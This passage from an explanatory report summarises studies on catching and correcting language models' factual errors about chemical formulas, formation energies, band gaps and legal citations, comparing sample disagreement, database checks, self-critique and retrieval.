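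Models that started with more errors gained more. Qwen3-235B's error rate for formulas fell from 46% to 1% and DeepSeek v4 Pro's from 20% to 2%. GPT-5.5 started at 1%, which left almost nothing to correct, and Claude Sonnet 5's fall from 10% to 8% was not statistically significant.

For comparison, Polat and colleagues flagged a claim if no value appeared in more than a quarter of eight samples. This caught 86% of errors about rare compounds, though they had expected it to miss them because they thought all eight samples would give the same wrong formula. The errors varied from sample to sample, and the most common formula appeared in only 21% of the samples on average. This may be because a formula has far more possible wrong values than a multiple-choice question.

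Comparing samples even did better than the database check on formation energies, the energy absorbed or released when a compound forms from its elements. It caught 67% of the wrong values, while the database check caught 31% because the program often failed to extract the values from the text. But only 36% of the values flagged by comparing samples were wrong. Semantic entropy raised that share to 51% and caught slightly fewer errors.

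### Finding an error is not enough to correct it

Disagreement among samples shows that an answer is doubtful without showing what the right one is. Polat and colleagues express the difference in a formula. Let $e_0$ be the share of claims that are wrong at first, $d$ the share of wrong claims that the check flags, and $r$ the share of flagged errors that the model then corrects. Let $f$ be the share of right claims that the check flags by mistake, and $b$ the share of those that the model makes wrong when it tries again. The error rate afterwards is

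$$e_1 = e_0(1 - d\,r) + (1-e_0)\,f\,b$$

For formulas, $e_0$ was 0.22, $d$ was 0.82 and $r$ was 0.97. Without the second term, the predicted error rate is 4.5%, close to the observed 4%. When the check supplied a reference value, models corrected 80% to 97% of the flagged errors of each type, so the main obstacle was finding the errors.

Polat and colleagues then combined the two methods for formation energies, comparing samples wherever the database check had found nothing. This raised the share of wrong values flagged during writing from 19% to about 94%, but the error rate didn't improve. The extra stage also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values. It gave the model no reference value, and only 46% of the flagged answers were right after a retry. In the formula, $d$ rose, but $r$ fell and $f$ became very large.

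Asking the model to criticize its own answer without outside information was even worse. For formation energies, the model corrected 35 wrong answers but changed 55 right ones to wrong ones, which raised the error rate from 31% to 38%.

More samples can help if a model has learned a value but recalls it unreliably. Keeping the top-ranked of eight answers left 21% of formation energies wrong, compared with 24% for the database correction. But if the model never learned the formula of a rare compound, none of the eight samples is likely to contain it, and only an outside source can supply it.

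### When the outside evidence misleads

A reference value can be correct and still be the wrong one to compare an answer with. One database listed calculated values for the band gap, which determines how well a material conducts electricity. Calculated band gaps are typically 1 to 2 electronvolts below measured ones. A simple comparison with the database flagged 116 of the models' answers as errors, but 107 of them were correct measured values. Accepting either kind of value removed all the apparent errors.

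Retrieval can also return the wrong record. When Polat and colleagues replaced the prepared reference facts with live searches, formulas were still almost always right, because a compound's name usually identifies it. For crystal structures and formation energies, the search covered only about a fifth of the materials and returned the most stable form of a material instead of the one in the question. Formatting caused another failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong, but the check corrected almost none of them because the model wrote them with special subscript characters that the program couldn't read.

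A check also has to cover the statement that the user relies on. On 52 tasks such as computing a molar mass from a formula, 83% of final answers were correct without any check, and 80% were correct when a program corrected only the formulas, a difference that could be due to chance. When the program also recalculated the final quantity, 90% were correct.

Looking up citations may leave much of a legal answer unchecked. In the Colombian study, only about half of the legal norms that models cited in free-text answers were correct, and the rest were either the wrong norm or didn't exist. A database of statutes could expose an invented citation immediately, but a person or system has to read a real law and understand the question to find that the law doesn't apply. Manrique and colleagues recommend grounding answers in legal sources but didn't test this. They cite an earlier study in which commercial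 legal research tools with retrieval still answered 17% to 33% of questions incorrectly.
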